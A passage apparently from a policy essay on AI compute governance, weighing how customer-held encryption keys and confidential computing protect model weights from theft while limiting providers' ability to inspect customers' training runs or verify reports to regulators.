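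The second order could also require the developer to deposit a sealed copy of the key with an independent custodian. The custodian would be a new target for thieves, but they would need the encrypted checkpoint as well as the key. The deposit would also protect the developer if it accidentally lost its own copy of the key during a long dispute.

Confidential systems for serving models, which some writers call *private AI clouds*, can put data further out of reach. *Private AI clouds are the future of inference*, a forum post, claims that a subpoena cannot compel access to users' questions in such a system. That may be true if the system never keeps the questions and nobody has a key to them. It is not true of a checkpoint, because the developer keeps it for reuse, and a court can direct an order at the developer even when an order to the provider would be useless.

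### Theft and outside inspection

The case for keeping keys away from providers is strong. A thief with a copy of the weights can run the model without any of the developer's safeguards, and suspending the developer's computing would not stop them. Customer-held keys and confidential computing make it much harder for a dishonest employee at the provider, or a hacker who breaks into its systems, to steal a usable model. They also limit what a foreign government could obtain from a data center on its territory, such as the one OpenAI plans to use in the United Arab Emirates.

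The same measures make it harder for the provider to inspect its customers' computing. Heim and colleagues wanted providers to verify what their customers had told the regulator, but a provider that cannot see inside the machines has less evidence to check. Asad and Grunseid note that confidential mode deliberately disables the tools engineers normally use to record what a chip is doing. The provider might still recognize a training run from its power use and network traffic, but it could not examine the model.

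If the goal is only to suspend computing, encryption is better on balance, because a provider can switch off its machines without being able to read the model. Encryption may also make a developer more willing to accept a suspension clause, since the developer would have more to fear from a shutdown that gave its weights to a provider with competing models.

Encryption makes it harder to decide whether a suspension was justified. An official who suspects that a model is dangerous cannot rely on the provider to check it, and the developer has an incentive to play down the danger. Attestation could help if the developer agreed to run software that reported the size or purpose of a job, since it would prove that the developer had started the agreed program. But it would not show what the model had learned, so somebody would still have to decrypt the weights and test them.
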